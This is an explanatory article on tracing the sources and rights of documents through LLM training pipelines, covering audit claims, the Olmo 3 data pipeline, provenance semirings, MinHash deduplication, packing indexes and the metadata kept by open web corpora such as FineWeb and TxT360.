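# Keeping Source and Rights Records Intact from Raw Data to Trained Model

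## What an audit of training data asks, and how documents become training tokens

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it by running trillions of words of existing text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Much of that text comes from the public web, and much of it belongs to someone. In an audit of training data, an auditor tries to find out after training what the text was, where it came from and on what terms the developer used it. The finished model offers little direct help. Its parameters do not link back to the training data by default, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Tracing the Data Trail*. The auditor therefore depends largely on provenance, the record kept along the way of where a piece of data came from and what happened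 to it afterwards.

Suppose a newspaper publisher asks whether one of its articles was used to train a particular model. The publisher could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Inclusion, exclusion, permission and influence

The publisher may only want to establish that the article was in the training data. One good record can settle this inclusion claim by tying the article to a place in the files the developer fed to the model. The parties have to agree on what counts as the article, because a syndicated copy on another site, a long quotation or a paraphrase could be in the data even if the publisher's own page is not.

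An exclusion claim, that the article was not in the data, is much harder to support because no single entry can prove it. The auditor needs a list of everything the developer used at every stage of training, some reason to believe the list is complete, and a way to search it by content, since a search for the publisher's web address would miss copies on other sites.

Permission is a separate matter again. Even if everyone accepts that the article was in the data, somebody still has to show who held the rights and what uses they allowed. That takes rights metadata: the recorded author, copyright notice, licence and permitted uses, ideally as they stood on the day of collection. (Whether a developer needs permission at all is a legal dispute of its own. In the American cases OpenAI relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without it.)

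Finally, the publisher may suspect that a particular answer came from its article. An influence claim is a claim that certain training data caused an output or changed its probability, and even a complete list of training documents cannot establish that. The clearest evidence would be a second model, trained in the same way without the article. But Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the computing cost of training one mid-sized model at about $2.75 million, so few people will pay for that comparison over one article. Researchers use substitutes instead. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, rank candidate documents by how well they support a model's response. This ranking is useful to an auditor, but a document can support a response without having influenced it. If a thousand pages report the same election result, the publisher's article may fully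 support the model's answer and have made no difference to it.

### One web page on its way into a model

Most developers say little about how they prepare their data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models, along with a long technical report. This section therefore follows the article through the Olmo 3 pipeline, and the figures below come from that report unless another source is named.

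**Crawl file.** The article usually enters through a crawl, an automated sweep of the web that takes web addresses and saves a capture of each page. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its crawls away, collected 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 archive, or about 382 tebibytes uncompressed. It stores captures in three formats: WARC files hold the website's raw response and details of the request, WAT files hold computed metadata, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted.

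**Text extraction.** An extraction program takes the raw page, including its menus, scripts and advertisements, and is meant to keep only the main text. Different programs return different text. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, compared three programs on 10,000 WARC files and found that Trafilatura produced noticeably less text than the other two. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, used Trafilatura and avoided the ready-made WET text because it contained leftover menu text. The Olmo 3 team used Resiliparse, but the main text of their report describes running it on WARC files and an appendix describes running it on WET files, so even this careful report leaves an auditor unsure which were used.

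**Language and quality filtering.** The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, dating from 2013 to 2024. Blocklists removed spam and adult sites. Length limits removed the most documents, about 103 billion, and other rules removed pages full of symbols or repeated text. A classifier then discarded pages that did not appear to be in English. This left 38.7 billion documents, still in plain text.

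**Deduplication.** The web contains many copies of the same text, and repeated crawls add more. The team first removed exact copies by computing a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keeping one document per hash. It then looked for near-copies with MinHash, a method that estimates how many short runs of tokens two documents share, and kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster. Finally, it cut passages within documents that were 500 bytes or longer (about 80 words of English) and appeared elsewhere, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

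**Mixing.** The article is now one document in a pool, and the developer decides how much of the pool to use. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. It combined them with academic PDFs, code, mathematics pages and encyclopedia articles. The training mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

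| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty captured pages were kept. A given text is more likely than that to survive, because deduplication mostly removes extra copies, but finding an article in a crawl is still only weak evidence that it was included in the training data.

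A tokenizer replaces the text with a list of integers, each standing for a word or a fragment of one. A 1,000-word article becomes roughly 1,300 integers.

**Packing and shuffling.** The model reads sequences of a fixed length, which was 8,192 tokens in the main phase of Olmo 3's training. The team joined documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of that length. Our article would take up about a sixth of a sequence, with unrelated documents on either side, though a cut might split it across two sequences. The training software then processes the sequences in a shuffled order that depends on a starting number called a seed.

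The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model processed 512 sequences at each step and was trained on the whole mix. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so it was not trained on about 7% of the mix in this phase. The shuffle determines which documents it missed, so an article can be in a model's published training mix even if the model was never trained on it.

It can also come back later. After the main phase, the team trained both models on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, including 22.4 billion from the better web pages. The selection also included a mathematics dataset that the team made by having another model rewrite existing web pages. When a page is rewritten this way, its content reaches the new model in different words, so a search for the original sentences will not find it.

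### Three levels of record

How fully an auditor can answer the publisher's question depends on how finely the records divide the data. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish six levels of data, from the open web down to individual tokens. Audits rely mainly on three levels of record.

Dataset-level provenance records the source of a whole dataset, such as "Common Crawl, 104 crawls, 2013 to 2024". Document-level provenance records the source of each document, for instance by keeping the web address and crawl date beside the text. Token-level provenance lets an auditor trace a stretch of tokens in the packed training files to the document it came from.

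*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) illustrates the practical differences with the case of an author who withdraws consent. A developer with dataset-level records can confirm that the author's work is somewhere in the collection, but must then delete the whole collection or leave it alone. With a record for each line of the data file (usually one document), the developer can find that author's lines and remove only those. Line-level records are not enough after tokenization and packing, because the packed file has no lines. Xue therefore adds a separate index that lists the token count and source of each document in order. Adding up the counts gives the position of any document in the packed file.

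Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" only for the origin of data and "lineage" for later changes to it. Many writers use "provenance" for both. An auditor needs both the address of the article and a list of the steps between that address and the training file. The survey also distinguishes tracing that relies on records made at the time from tracing that starts with a model's output and searches for likely sources. Sometimes an outsider can do only the second kind, which yields an inference about the source rather than a record of it.

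### A web address is not a title deed

Even a perfect provenance record does not establish permission to use a text. The record for our article may give the correct address, date and position in the training file without identifying the copyright owner. The text at that address might have been written by a staff reporter, a freelancer who kept the copyright, or a news agency that licensed it to the paper, or it might have been copied from another site.

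Text is often copied between websites, so a document's address is an unreliable guide to who holds the rights. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the filtered Olmo pool. Many were repeat captures of the same page, but Ettinger and colleagues also describe documents that appear on several domains with only the header or footer changed. When only one copy is kept, its address may well belong to a site with no rights in the text.

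A useful record therefore keeps the two kinds of information in separate fields. Xue's system stores the file path, authors, licence and year individually, and it passes on only the authorship that the source has already established, for example through a wiki page's edit history. Most web pages have no such history, so most of a training corpus may have no reliable author to pass on.

### Who asks, and what they can see

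**The developer** has the best view, at least in principle, since it ran every stage. But Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, found that companies often scatter the relevant records across separate tools or never make them. They propose a dated log that would reveal any later tampering. For the training data, it would include at least the source of each part of the corpus, the method of collection, the licence and restrictions, the filtering and deduplication policies and the resulting dataset versions. It would also include decisions, such as who approved an exception for a doubtful source, which matters for permission and can't be found in the data itself.

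**A regulator** can see what the law allows it to demand. Ojewale and colleagues cite Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. These logs cover the system in operation, so they would not by themselves show our publisher what went into the model beforehand.

A court can order a company to hand over its data, but the order may take time to have any effect. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023. In July 2026, the Times and other publishers accused OpenAI of withholding information on how it trains its systems and asked the court to penalize the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). "The evidence is in OpenAI's training data sets and ChatGPT output logs," they wrote. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the litigation. The two sides were still fighting over access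 to the evidence more than two and a half years after the suit began.

**A rights holder** without a court order has to work from its own articles, the model's public answers and whatever the crawlers publish. Crawlers' records are more useful now that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of Common Crawl's index that anyone can search from a laptop. The index has one row for each crawled page, with a pointer to the stored content. A match shows that Common Crawl captured the page, but not that any developer used it. It can still suggest use, since Common Crawl has been a large source of training data. According to Press Gazette, the Times stated in its complaint that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

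A missing page is even harder to interpret. Common Crawl has agreed to remove the Times's material from its archives. The Atlantic later reported that some was still there, and Common Crawl's director denied misleading publishers. Because the archives can change at publishers' request, they are an unreliable guide to what a developer downloaded years ago.

An outside researcher may have access only to the model, not its training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes the auditor can submit a text and get back the probability the model assigns to each token. To audit fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset, the auditor also needs access to the model as it was before that round. The results are statistical evidence about whether a text was in the training data, and don't show who owned it. For Olmo 3, the researcher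 could search the released training mix instead, though the institute describes it as a reconstruction of the data sampled during the actual runs.

A developer can therefore keep good internal records without opening them to outsiders, or open records that are incomplete. A company with a complete token-level index could check within minutes whether the publisher's article was included, and still decline to tell the publisher. An open corpus with no author or licence fields would let the publisher find the article, but would not show whether its use was permitted. If the company opens its internal log, the publisher still needs some assurance that the log describes the training run that produced the model.

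## What each processing step does to source and rights records in principle

Some processing steps destroy information about sources even when the software works as intended. Database researchers studied this problem before large language models existed. In *Why and Where* (2001), Buneman, Khanna and Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance for the result of a database query. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced whether a result appears. Where-provenance identifies where in the source data the query copied a value from. In *Data Provenance*, a talk the same year, they warned that people typically lose this information when they copy or transform a database.

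*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query combines the tables to list every agency that runs boat tours, with its phone number. BayTours, one of the agencies listed, runs two boat tours, so its why-provenance has two entries: its agency row with the Santa Cruz tour, and the same row with the Monterey tour. Either pair is enough to put BayTours on the list. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the agency table.

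For a document in a training corpus, why-provenance would list every captured page that could have supplied the text, while where-provenance would give the page from which the pipeline copied it. A corpus that stores one web address per document has only where-provenance, and even that depends on how the program is written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same result can still differ in where-provenance, for instance if one takes the agency's name from the agency table and the other takes it from the tour table. Likewise, two deduplication programs can output the same text with different addresses because each kept a different copy.

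### Sources that add and sources that multiply

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (*Provenance Semirings*, 2007) found a way to record how sources combine. They give each input row a symbol and carry the symbols through the query as an algebraic expression. The query adds two rows' symbols if either row is enough to produce a result, and multiplies them if the result needs both. The symbol 0 marks an absent row, and 1 marks a row that is present but untracked. These expressions follow the rules of a commutative semiring, where addition and multiplication work in the familiar way (including that anything times 0 is 0) but there need not be subtraction.

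In the worked example, one result has the expression 2s² + rs, which means the query can produce it in three ways, two using row s twice and one using r and s together. Another result has the expression 2r² + rs. A plain list of contributing rows would be the same for both, but the expressions show what happens if the owner of row r withdraws it. Setting r to 0 reduces the first expression to 2s², so that result survives, and the second to 0, so that result disappears.

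The main steps of a training pipeline can be written as operations in this algebra. A filter multiplies a document's symbol by 1 if it keeps the document and by 0 if it removes it. Deduplication adds the symbols of the copies, because any one of them could have supplied the text. Packing multiplies the symbols of the documents it combines, because a sequence that contains parts of two documents depends on both.

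| Step | Operation | What a complete record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Multiply by 1 or 0 | d if the document passes, 0 if it fails |
| Deduplication | Add | p + a + b for a text with three copies |
| Packing | Multiply | d₁ · d₂ for a sequence with parts of two documents |

The algebra does not fit processing steps exactly, because near-copies are not fully interchangeable and some steps compare documents with one another, such as a rule that keeps only the newest copy or discards the worst 40% of each topic. Summers (2026) notes in *Data Flow Control* that researchers have no universally accepted way to write the provenance of set difference or of calculations that depend on row order. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) defines provenance for a wider range of data preparation steps, including ones that add to or merge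 datasets. The algebra is still a useful guide to what a full record would hold, and most losses come from pipelines that keep only part of the expression.

### How a pipeline finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. Many developers use MinHash to find near-copies. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the MinHash settings used for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl crawls. The procedure has four steps.

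1. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs found in either.
2. It applies 112 hash functions to every run. For each function it keeps only the smallest result, so a document of any length becomes a list of 112 numbers.
3. It divides the list into 14 bands of 8 numbers.
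4. If two documents have the same 8 numbers in at least one band, they become a candidate pair.

For any one hash function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest hash is s. This is because each run in the combined set from both documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two documents' smallest hashes match only if that run occurs in both.

With r numbers in a band, the probability that all of them agree is sʳ, so a band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The probability that the documents become a candidate pair is therefore:

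1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

FineWeb uses 14 bands (b) of 8 hashes (r). For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, each band matches with a probability of 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, and fails to match with a probability of about 0.90. The probability that all 14 fail is about 0.23, so the documents have about a 77% chance of being matched. RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, used 450 bands of 20 hashes. By the same formula, its cut-off is much sharper, but it requires computing about 80 times as many hashes.

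| Similarity of the two documents | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Chance therefore partly determines whether a corpus contains one or two records for a pair of similar pages. Under FineWeb's settings, nearly a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 are missed, and one in twenty pairs at 0.50 is matched even though much of the text differs. Some developers check the candidate matches before deleting anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second test that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, though the developers skipped it for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters.

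FineWeb has no such second test. Its program also chains matches together. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. It then keeps one document from the cluster at random. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another web dataset, reports some clusters with hundreds of thousands of documents. If a pipeline keeps one document from a cluster like that, a single address represents the whole cluster.

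A test in *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on Armenian language models, suggests that an auditor who reran deduplication later would recover only part of the list of copies. The paper compared its own program, which also used 14 bands of 8 hashes, with a second tool on a sample of 100,000 documents. The two made the same keep-or-remove decision for 99.2% of documents, but the second tool reproduced only 71.9% of the clusters exactly. The second tool cut the text into runs of 30 characters instead of five words, so an auditor with the original code and unchanged input files should do better, but saving the clusters during the original run is safer.

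Deduplication can also make dataset-level records incomplete. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a training mix with three large web datasets, all derived from Common Crawl, so the same page could appear in all three. The developers removed exact copies, then compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and removed documents that were too similar. This removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlap between the three web datasets. A record that credits a surviving page to one dataset may therefore leave out others that also contained it.

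### Three copies with conflicting licences

Suppose a crawl contains three nearly identical copies of a newspaper article. The publisher's page (p) carries the notice "all rights reserved". An aggregator's page (a) has no notice. A blogger's page (b) carries a CC BY notice, a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse a work if they give credit, but the blogger had no right to license the article.

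The complete record is p + a + b. If the deduplication program keeps one copy at random, together with that copy's address and licence, the corpus is equally likely to end up with the true source, the aggregator's address and no licence, or a false statement that anyone may reuse the article. If the crawler saved the aggregator's page five times and the other pages once each, the chance of keeping the publisher's copy falls from one in three to one in seven.

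The order of the steps also matters. If a developer who wants only openly licensed text runs a licence filter after deduplication, the article passes the filter one time in three. If the filter runs first, it removes the publisher's page and the aggregator's page and leaves only the blog. The article then always passes under the wrong licence, and the filter has already removed the page that would have exposed the mistake.

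A full record would also help if the publisher asked the developer to remove its page. Setting p to 0 leaves a + b, so another copy would take the page's place the next time the developer built the corpus. A developer that had recorded only the publisher's address would not know to expect this.

The same expression is not a reliable way to work out the article's licence. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) describes a similar calculation for secrecy. Each source has a level from public to top secret. A result that needs several sources takes the strictest of their levels, and a result with alternative derivations takes the most lenient. This is reasonable for secrets, because there is little point in classifying a fact that someone could derive from public sources alone. Applied to the three copies, however, the rule would give the article a CC BY licence just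 because one copy has that label.

According to the licence text in AboutCode's licence database, a Creative Commons licence grants only permissions that the licensor "has authority to grant". The blogger had no authority over the article, so the label gives no permission to use it.

Two of the three pages exist only because somebody copied the original, but they look like alternatives because the crawl contains them as separate pages. If a and b now stand for those acts of copying, the expression becomes p + p·a + p·b, or p(1 + a + b). Every term depends on p, so the whole expression is 0 without the publisher's permission. The algebra gives the right answer if the expression includes the copying, but a crawl does not record who copied from whom.

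Sometimes the lenient rule is correct. An author may post an essay on a personal site with all rights reserved and also give it to an archive under CC BY. Readers can then choose the CC BY terms. Always picking the strictest label would block that essay, along with any public domain speech that a website has reposted above a standard copyright footer. To decide which label applies, an auditor has to know who attached each one and whether they had the right to.

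Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe an eight-terabyte dataset of public domain and openly licensed text. To avoid "license laundering", their term for redistributing a work under a wrong licence, they accepted only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They concede that some mislabelled works may have got in anyway. Whole collections can also be mislabelled. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, give the example of Books3, a set of 196,640 books that came from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT software licence. Even a valid licence on a collection may not cover its contents. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the ODC-By licence on FineWeb does not extend to the individual documents.

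### Documents with passages missing

When a pipeline removes whole documents, the remaining ones stay complete. Many pipelines also remove repeated lines or passages, which can leave gaps in the documents they keep.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows how much text this can affect. Wang, Wang and colleagues removed near-copies of whole documents from a corpus and found that lines occurring only once made up 54.2% of the remaining text by length. The rest was in lines that also appeared elsewhere.

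Their program divides each document into chunks of at least 32 characters, breaking at line and sentence ends where it can. It replaces numbers with a placeholder, hashes the result and counts each chunk across the corpus. It keeps more copies of short, fairly rare chunks, choosing which copies to keep by document ID order. It deletes surplus copies wherever they form a stretch of 100 characters or more. On FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, whole-document deduplication reduced 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and this program then cut the total to 905 billion.

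Suppose our article quotes a paragraph from a government report that hundreds of other pages also quote. The program may delete the paragraph from the article and keep it in a document with a lower ID. The article's address is still correct, but a search for its full text will fail, and an ordinary document-level record won't show that the paragraph is missing. Similarly, if other sites quoted a paragraph of the publisher's own writing from the article, that paragraph may now survive only under one of their addresses.

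Rights notices are especially likely to be removed. Wang and colleagues found that the most frequent chunks were mostly page templates, menus, advertisements and similar material, including copyright and licence statements. Because the program ignores differences in numbers, it treats "© 2023" and "© 2024" versions of a notice as the same text. Under the final settings, it keeps all three copies of a 60-character chunk that occurs three times, but allows only one copy if the chunk occurs a thousand times. A short notice can survive if the text on both sides of it is unique, but in a page footer it usually sits next to other repeated text. Unless the developer has already copied the notice into a separate field, the article may lose its only statement of who owns it.

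Some deduplication methods may remove every copy of a passage. Searching a huge corpus for repeated passages takes a lot of computation, so developers often split it into shards and search each one separately. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which a copy is kept only if it is the only one in its shard. With C copies spread at random over N shards, the expected number of copies kept is C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1). For 1,000 copies in 100 shards, that is about 0.04, so the passage will probably disappear from the corpus.

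Cutting repeated passages can improve a model. In the FineWeb-Edu experiment, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 51.5 with whole-document deduplication alone to 52.9 with the passage method added. But Penedo and colleagues got worse models from a simpler rule that kept one copy of each line, which removed 77.8% of the tokens, and from two variants of it. Removing near-copies across all 96 crawls at once also helped very little, so they deduplicated each crawl separately. They chose this method for the quality of the models, but it is also better for auditors because the same article can remain in FineWeb once for each crawl that captured it, with a separate address and date each time.

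### Finding a document again after packing

Packing loses less than it seems to. Take three documents of 400, 250 and 350 tokens, and sequences of 512 tokens.

| Sequence | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | All 400 tokens of document 1, then the first 112 tokens of document 2 |
| 2 | The last 138 tokens of document 2, all 350 tokens of document 3, then 24 tokens of whatever comes next |

The cut splits document 2 into pieces of 112 and 138 tokens. In the algebra, the first sequence is d₁ · d₂, which identifies the two documents but not the boundary between them. It does not give their order either, since d₁ · d₂ equals d₂ · d₁. An auditor who wants to find a particular document needs where-provenance.

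According to ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance* page, the tool can record the source cell of every value in a database query result, but this feature is off by default because it slows every query. Tracking sources through packing is much easier because the tokens stay in their original order. The developer only has to save the documents' token counts in that order (400, 250, 350), as with Xue's index.

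The running totals are 400, 650 and 1,000, so document 2 occupies tokens 401 to 650 of the packed text. The first sequence ends at token 512, so document 2 occupies positions 401 to 512 of the first sequence and 1 to 138 of the second. The calculation also works in reverse. Position 100 of the second sequence is token 612 overall, which belongs to document 2.

The token counts must be exact, because omitting one document from the list makes every later boundary wrong. The list must also include any markers that the software inserts between documents. The counts must come from the tokenizer that the developer used for the model. FineWeb stores a token count with each document, but Penedo and colleagues calculated it with the tokenizer for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, so it would give the wrong positions for a model with a different tokenizer. If the training software shuffles the sequences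 afterwards, the auditor also needs the seed or the final order.

### Why an exclusion claim needs a removal log

A filter causes a different kind of loss. Since 0 times anything is 0, a rejected document leaves no trace in the output. The filtered corpus looks the same whether the filter removed an article or the crawler never captured it. The theory has no simple remedy. Ten years after the original paper, Tannen said it was still not clear how to track negative information, such as why an expected result is missing.

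The publisher might find its article in Common Crawl's index while the developer cannot find that web address in the training files. A filter may have rejected the page, or the deduplication program may have kept the blogger's copy, which would leave the article in the training data under another address. The developer could search for the text itself, but a search for the whole article can also fail if a program has cut some of its paragraphs.

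A removal log would help to separate these cases. For each removed document, it would need to record an identifier, a hash of the text and the rule that led to the removal, plus the identifier of the remaining copy if the document was a duplicate. For passage deduplication, it would need to list the deleted passages. The pipeline works without this log, and a developer can train a good model without saving a list of the removed documents.

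Developers are more likely to publish totals. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which presents a small language model as an auditable study, reports that one stage examined 9,653,444 records and kept 2,961,947, and gives the main reasons for rejection, such as low quality scores and repeated lines. These totals help an outsider judge whether a pipeline behaved sensibly, but a publisher can't use them to find out whether its article was among the 6.7 million rejected records.

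A full log of removed documents would be large but manageable. The Olmo 3 pipeline removed about 243 billion web documents before mixing. A log with 50 bytes for each document, enough for a hash and a few short codes, would take up about 12 terabytes, a small fraction of a single month's crawl.

Even then, the log alone would not prove that the text was excluded from the training data. A filter might have rejected the publisher's page but let the blogger's copy through, so the developer would still have to search the final training files for the text.

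### Rewritten text

Every step so far leaves at least some of the original wording in place, so a text search can still find it. Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rewords web pages as it did for one of Olmo 3's mathematics datasets, removes that wording too. Hohensinner and colleagues note that until recently, people wrote all the datasets used for fine-tuning and published them with licences.

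Where-provenance depends on copying, and a thorough rewrite copies almost nothing. Suppose the new version shares 10% of its five-word runs with the original, measured as before. Under FineWeb's settings, the chance that MinHash would match the two is about one in seven million. Searching for longer runs works no better. *MobileLLM-R2* removed any training document, synthetic ones included, that shared a run of 13 consecutive units of text with a test question, but a reworded test question would pass this check. Comparing embeddings might lead an auditor to pages on the same subject, but these would include other newspapers' reports of the same event, so a match would be weak evidence of which page the model rewrote.

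Why-provenance still exists in principle, because the source page was a necessary input to the rewriting model. But the rewritten passage also depends on the model, and therefore on all of that model's training data, so its rights status is hard to determine even if the source page is known. Kandpal and colleagues left model-generated text out of the Common Pile because it was unsettled whether developers may put any licence they choose on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

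A developer can preserve the link to the source page by storing the page's identifier, the rewriting model's name and the instructions with each new passage as the model produces it. If the developer does not record this link at that point, an auditor will not be able to find the page by matching text.

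## Which records open training corpora and their tools actually keep

A complete record for one training document would include the page it came from, its owner and licence, the copies that deduplication removed, and its position in the packed files. Several groups have released the corpora they built, so anyone can check how much of this information they kept. The companies behind most commercial models release nothing comparable, and their records may be better or worse than those of the open projects. The released corpora therefore show only what is practical with trillions of tokens.

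### Addresses, dates and crawl files

FineWeb is typical of the large web corpora. Hugging Face's *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces one row of the dataset, a description of a peanut butter crème brûlée from allrecipes.co.uk. Besides the text, the row contains the page's URL, the name of the crawl, the time of capture (October 15, 2021), the path of the WARC file, Common Crawl's identifier for the capture, the language and the token count (69). It has no field for an author, a licence or the number of duplicates.

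An auditor can use the path and the identifier to find the original capture of a page and read any copyright notice in its footer, which the extraction program is meant to drop. This only works while Common Crawl keeps the capture. Common Crawl has agreed to remove the New York Times's material, so the link may fail for the publishers most likely to need it.

The DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, a corpus of 3 billion documents and 4 trillion tokens, copies much of the header of each WARC record. The copied fields include the address, the date, the record's identifier and a digest, which is a hash of the page as the server sent it. Two captures with the same digest are identical, so an auditor could use digests to find repeat captures of an unchanged page without comparing text.

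Dolma, the corpus that the Allen Institute built for its first OLMo models, keeps the address, crawl file and download date of its web pages. For OLMo 2, the institute took most of the text from DCLM-baseline.

| Corpus (web pages) | Address | Crawl file | Date | Licence per document | Duplicate count | Addresses of removed duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
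| FineWeb2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DCLM-baseline | Yes | Record identifier only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dolma | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| TxT360 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by crawl | No |

All five corpora have good provenance for each document copy they kept. If our publisher's page survived deduplication, the publisher could find it by its address in any of them. None includes a licence for each document. The CC BY licence on DCLM-baseline as a whole, like FineWeb's collection licence, does not give permission to use other people's articles.

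### What TxT360 records about duplicates

TxT360 keeps more information about duplicates than the others. In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) describe combining 99 Common Crawl crawls with other sources, such as court opinions, patents and academic papers, into a corpus of about 5 trillion tokens and deduplicating all of it together. For each text with duplicates, they saved the number of matching documents, the number of crawls those documents came from and how many came from each crawl.

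Their example is a shopping site's page about televisions, captured in July 2024. Its record shows 166 matching documents from 57 crawls, including two from the July 2024 crawl and one from the crawl before it. Since there are more documents than crawls, at least one crawl must have held several copies. These could be repeat captures of one page or copies on different sites. The published schema has no field for the other copies' addresses, so an auditor can't tell which.

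If this were the record for our newspaper article, the publisher would learn from it that an aggregator or a blogger might have copied the text, and could narrow the search from 99 crawls to 57. But the publisher would still have to search those crawls for the text itself, because Common Crawl's index lists pages by address.

Some of the records are incomplete. Another example has seven matching documents, with one from each of three crawls and four marked "unknown". Early in deduplication, the team kept only the total number of matches for each text. When they later wanted the breakdown by crawl, rerunning the deduplication would have cost too much, so they labelled the missing part "unknown". The crawl count leaves out the unknown documents, so the "3" in this example is only a minimum.

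Saving the addresses would have taken some space, but little compared with the resources needed to process 99 crawls. The television page has 358 words, or about 2 kilobytes. A 16-byte identifier for each of the other copies would add about 2.6 kilobytes, slightly more than the text itself. TxT360 also sorts its documents into folders by number of duplicates, and the top folder allows for up to 30 million duplicates per document. A list of that many identifiers would take up about 480 megabytes, so it would make more sense to keep such lists in a separate file than to attach them to each document.

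The team intended the counts to help developers repeat widely copied texts during training, and it offers a recipe that expands the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a Hugging Face dataset covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, the TxT360 weights repeat a text three times if it has two to five duplicates and ten times if it has more than a thousand. The count can therefore also help an auditor estimate how often an article appeared in a model's training data, as long as the developer followed the recipe.

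A later version of TxT360 added synthetic text. For one subset, the team used a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to write questions and answers about each document. They appended these to the document and kept its original metadata, so an auditor can trace every question back to its source page. However, the page's URL is now also attached to sentences that never appeared there. The dataset description gives the model's name, but the published format has no separate field for it in each document.

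Another added subset joins each Wikipedia article to the abstracts of the articles it links to. The published example has the titles of those articles in the text but no metadata. An auditor could probably use the titles to find the sources, but not the versions the team used.

### Why the addresses of duplicates disappear

FineWeb and FineWeb2 lose different parts of the record. Hugging Face deduplicated FineWeb one crawl at a time, so an article that appeared in 20 crawls can have 20 rows. It deduplicated FineWeb2 across all 96 crawls within each language, so the same article would have one row, with a count of 20 in its metadata.

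FineWeb2 saved each text's duplicate count to decide which texts to repeat. In French, its quality filters had rejected an unusually high share of texts that occurred only once and of the most heavily copied texts. FineWeb2 therefore gave the highest weight, ten repetitions, to the duplicate count with the lowest rejection rate. An auditor who wants to know how often a model read a FineWeb2 document needs these weights as well as the duplicate count.

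The deduplication program does have the full list of copies for a while. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a corpus of European Portuguese, explains that Datatrove (Hugging Face's data processing library) groups all matching documents into clusters before it deletes any. The Portuguese team modified the program so that users can skip the deletion and label every document with its cluster's number and size. With this option, the publisher's, aggregator's and blogger's pages would all stay in the corpus, each with its own address and the same cluster number.

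A Bloom filter, which the DCLM and Common Pile developers used, keeps no such list. It is a long row of bits, all initially 0. The program hashes each run of words to choose a few positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. If all the bits for a run are already 1, the same words have probably appeared before. The filter takes up little space because it stores only these bits, so it has no record of where the words first appeared. DCLM-baseline has a field for the number of word runs in each document that the filter identified as repeats, but this measures how much of the text was repeated, not how many copies existed.

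RedPajama-V2, another large web corpus, keeps a partial record of duplicates. According to a user's comment in *FineWeb and Redpajamav2 deduplication*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, the corpus's developers published the exact duplicates they found, but only MinHash signatures for near-copies, which leaves the matching to the user. An auditor could start from these signatures instead of computing them.

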